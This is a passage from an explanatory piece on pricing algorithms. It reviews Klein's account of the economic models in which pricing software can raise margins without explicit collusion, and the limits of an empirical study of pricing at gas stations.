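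But other mechanisms could raise margins when competitors adopt software. Klein discusses a model by Brown and MacKay in which firms use pricing rules that update prices at different speeds. The slower firm knows that the faster one will react to its price, and both end up charging more, although neither rule involves learning. He also discusses a model by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt in which firms ignore their competitors when estimating demand. These firms underestimate how many customers a high price would lose, so they charge too much. Margins could also rise if competitors use the same vendor.

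Assad and colleagues did not observe the algorithms, so although their study is evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, it cannot confirm that the stations used Q-learning or that their strategies formed a Nash equilibrium. Klein thinks it unlikely that any firm relies on Q-learning alone, because the algorithm needs a lot of costly experimentation and may have to relearn its strategy whenever costs, demand or competitors change.
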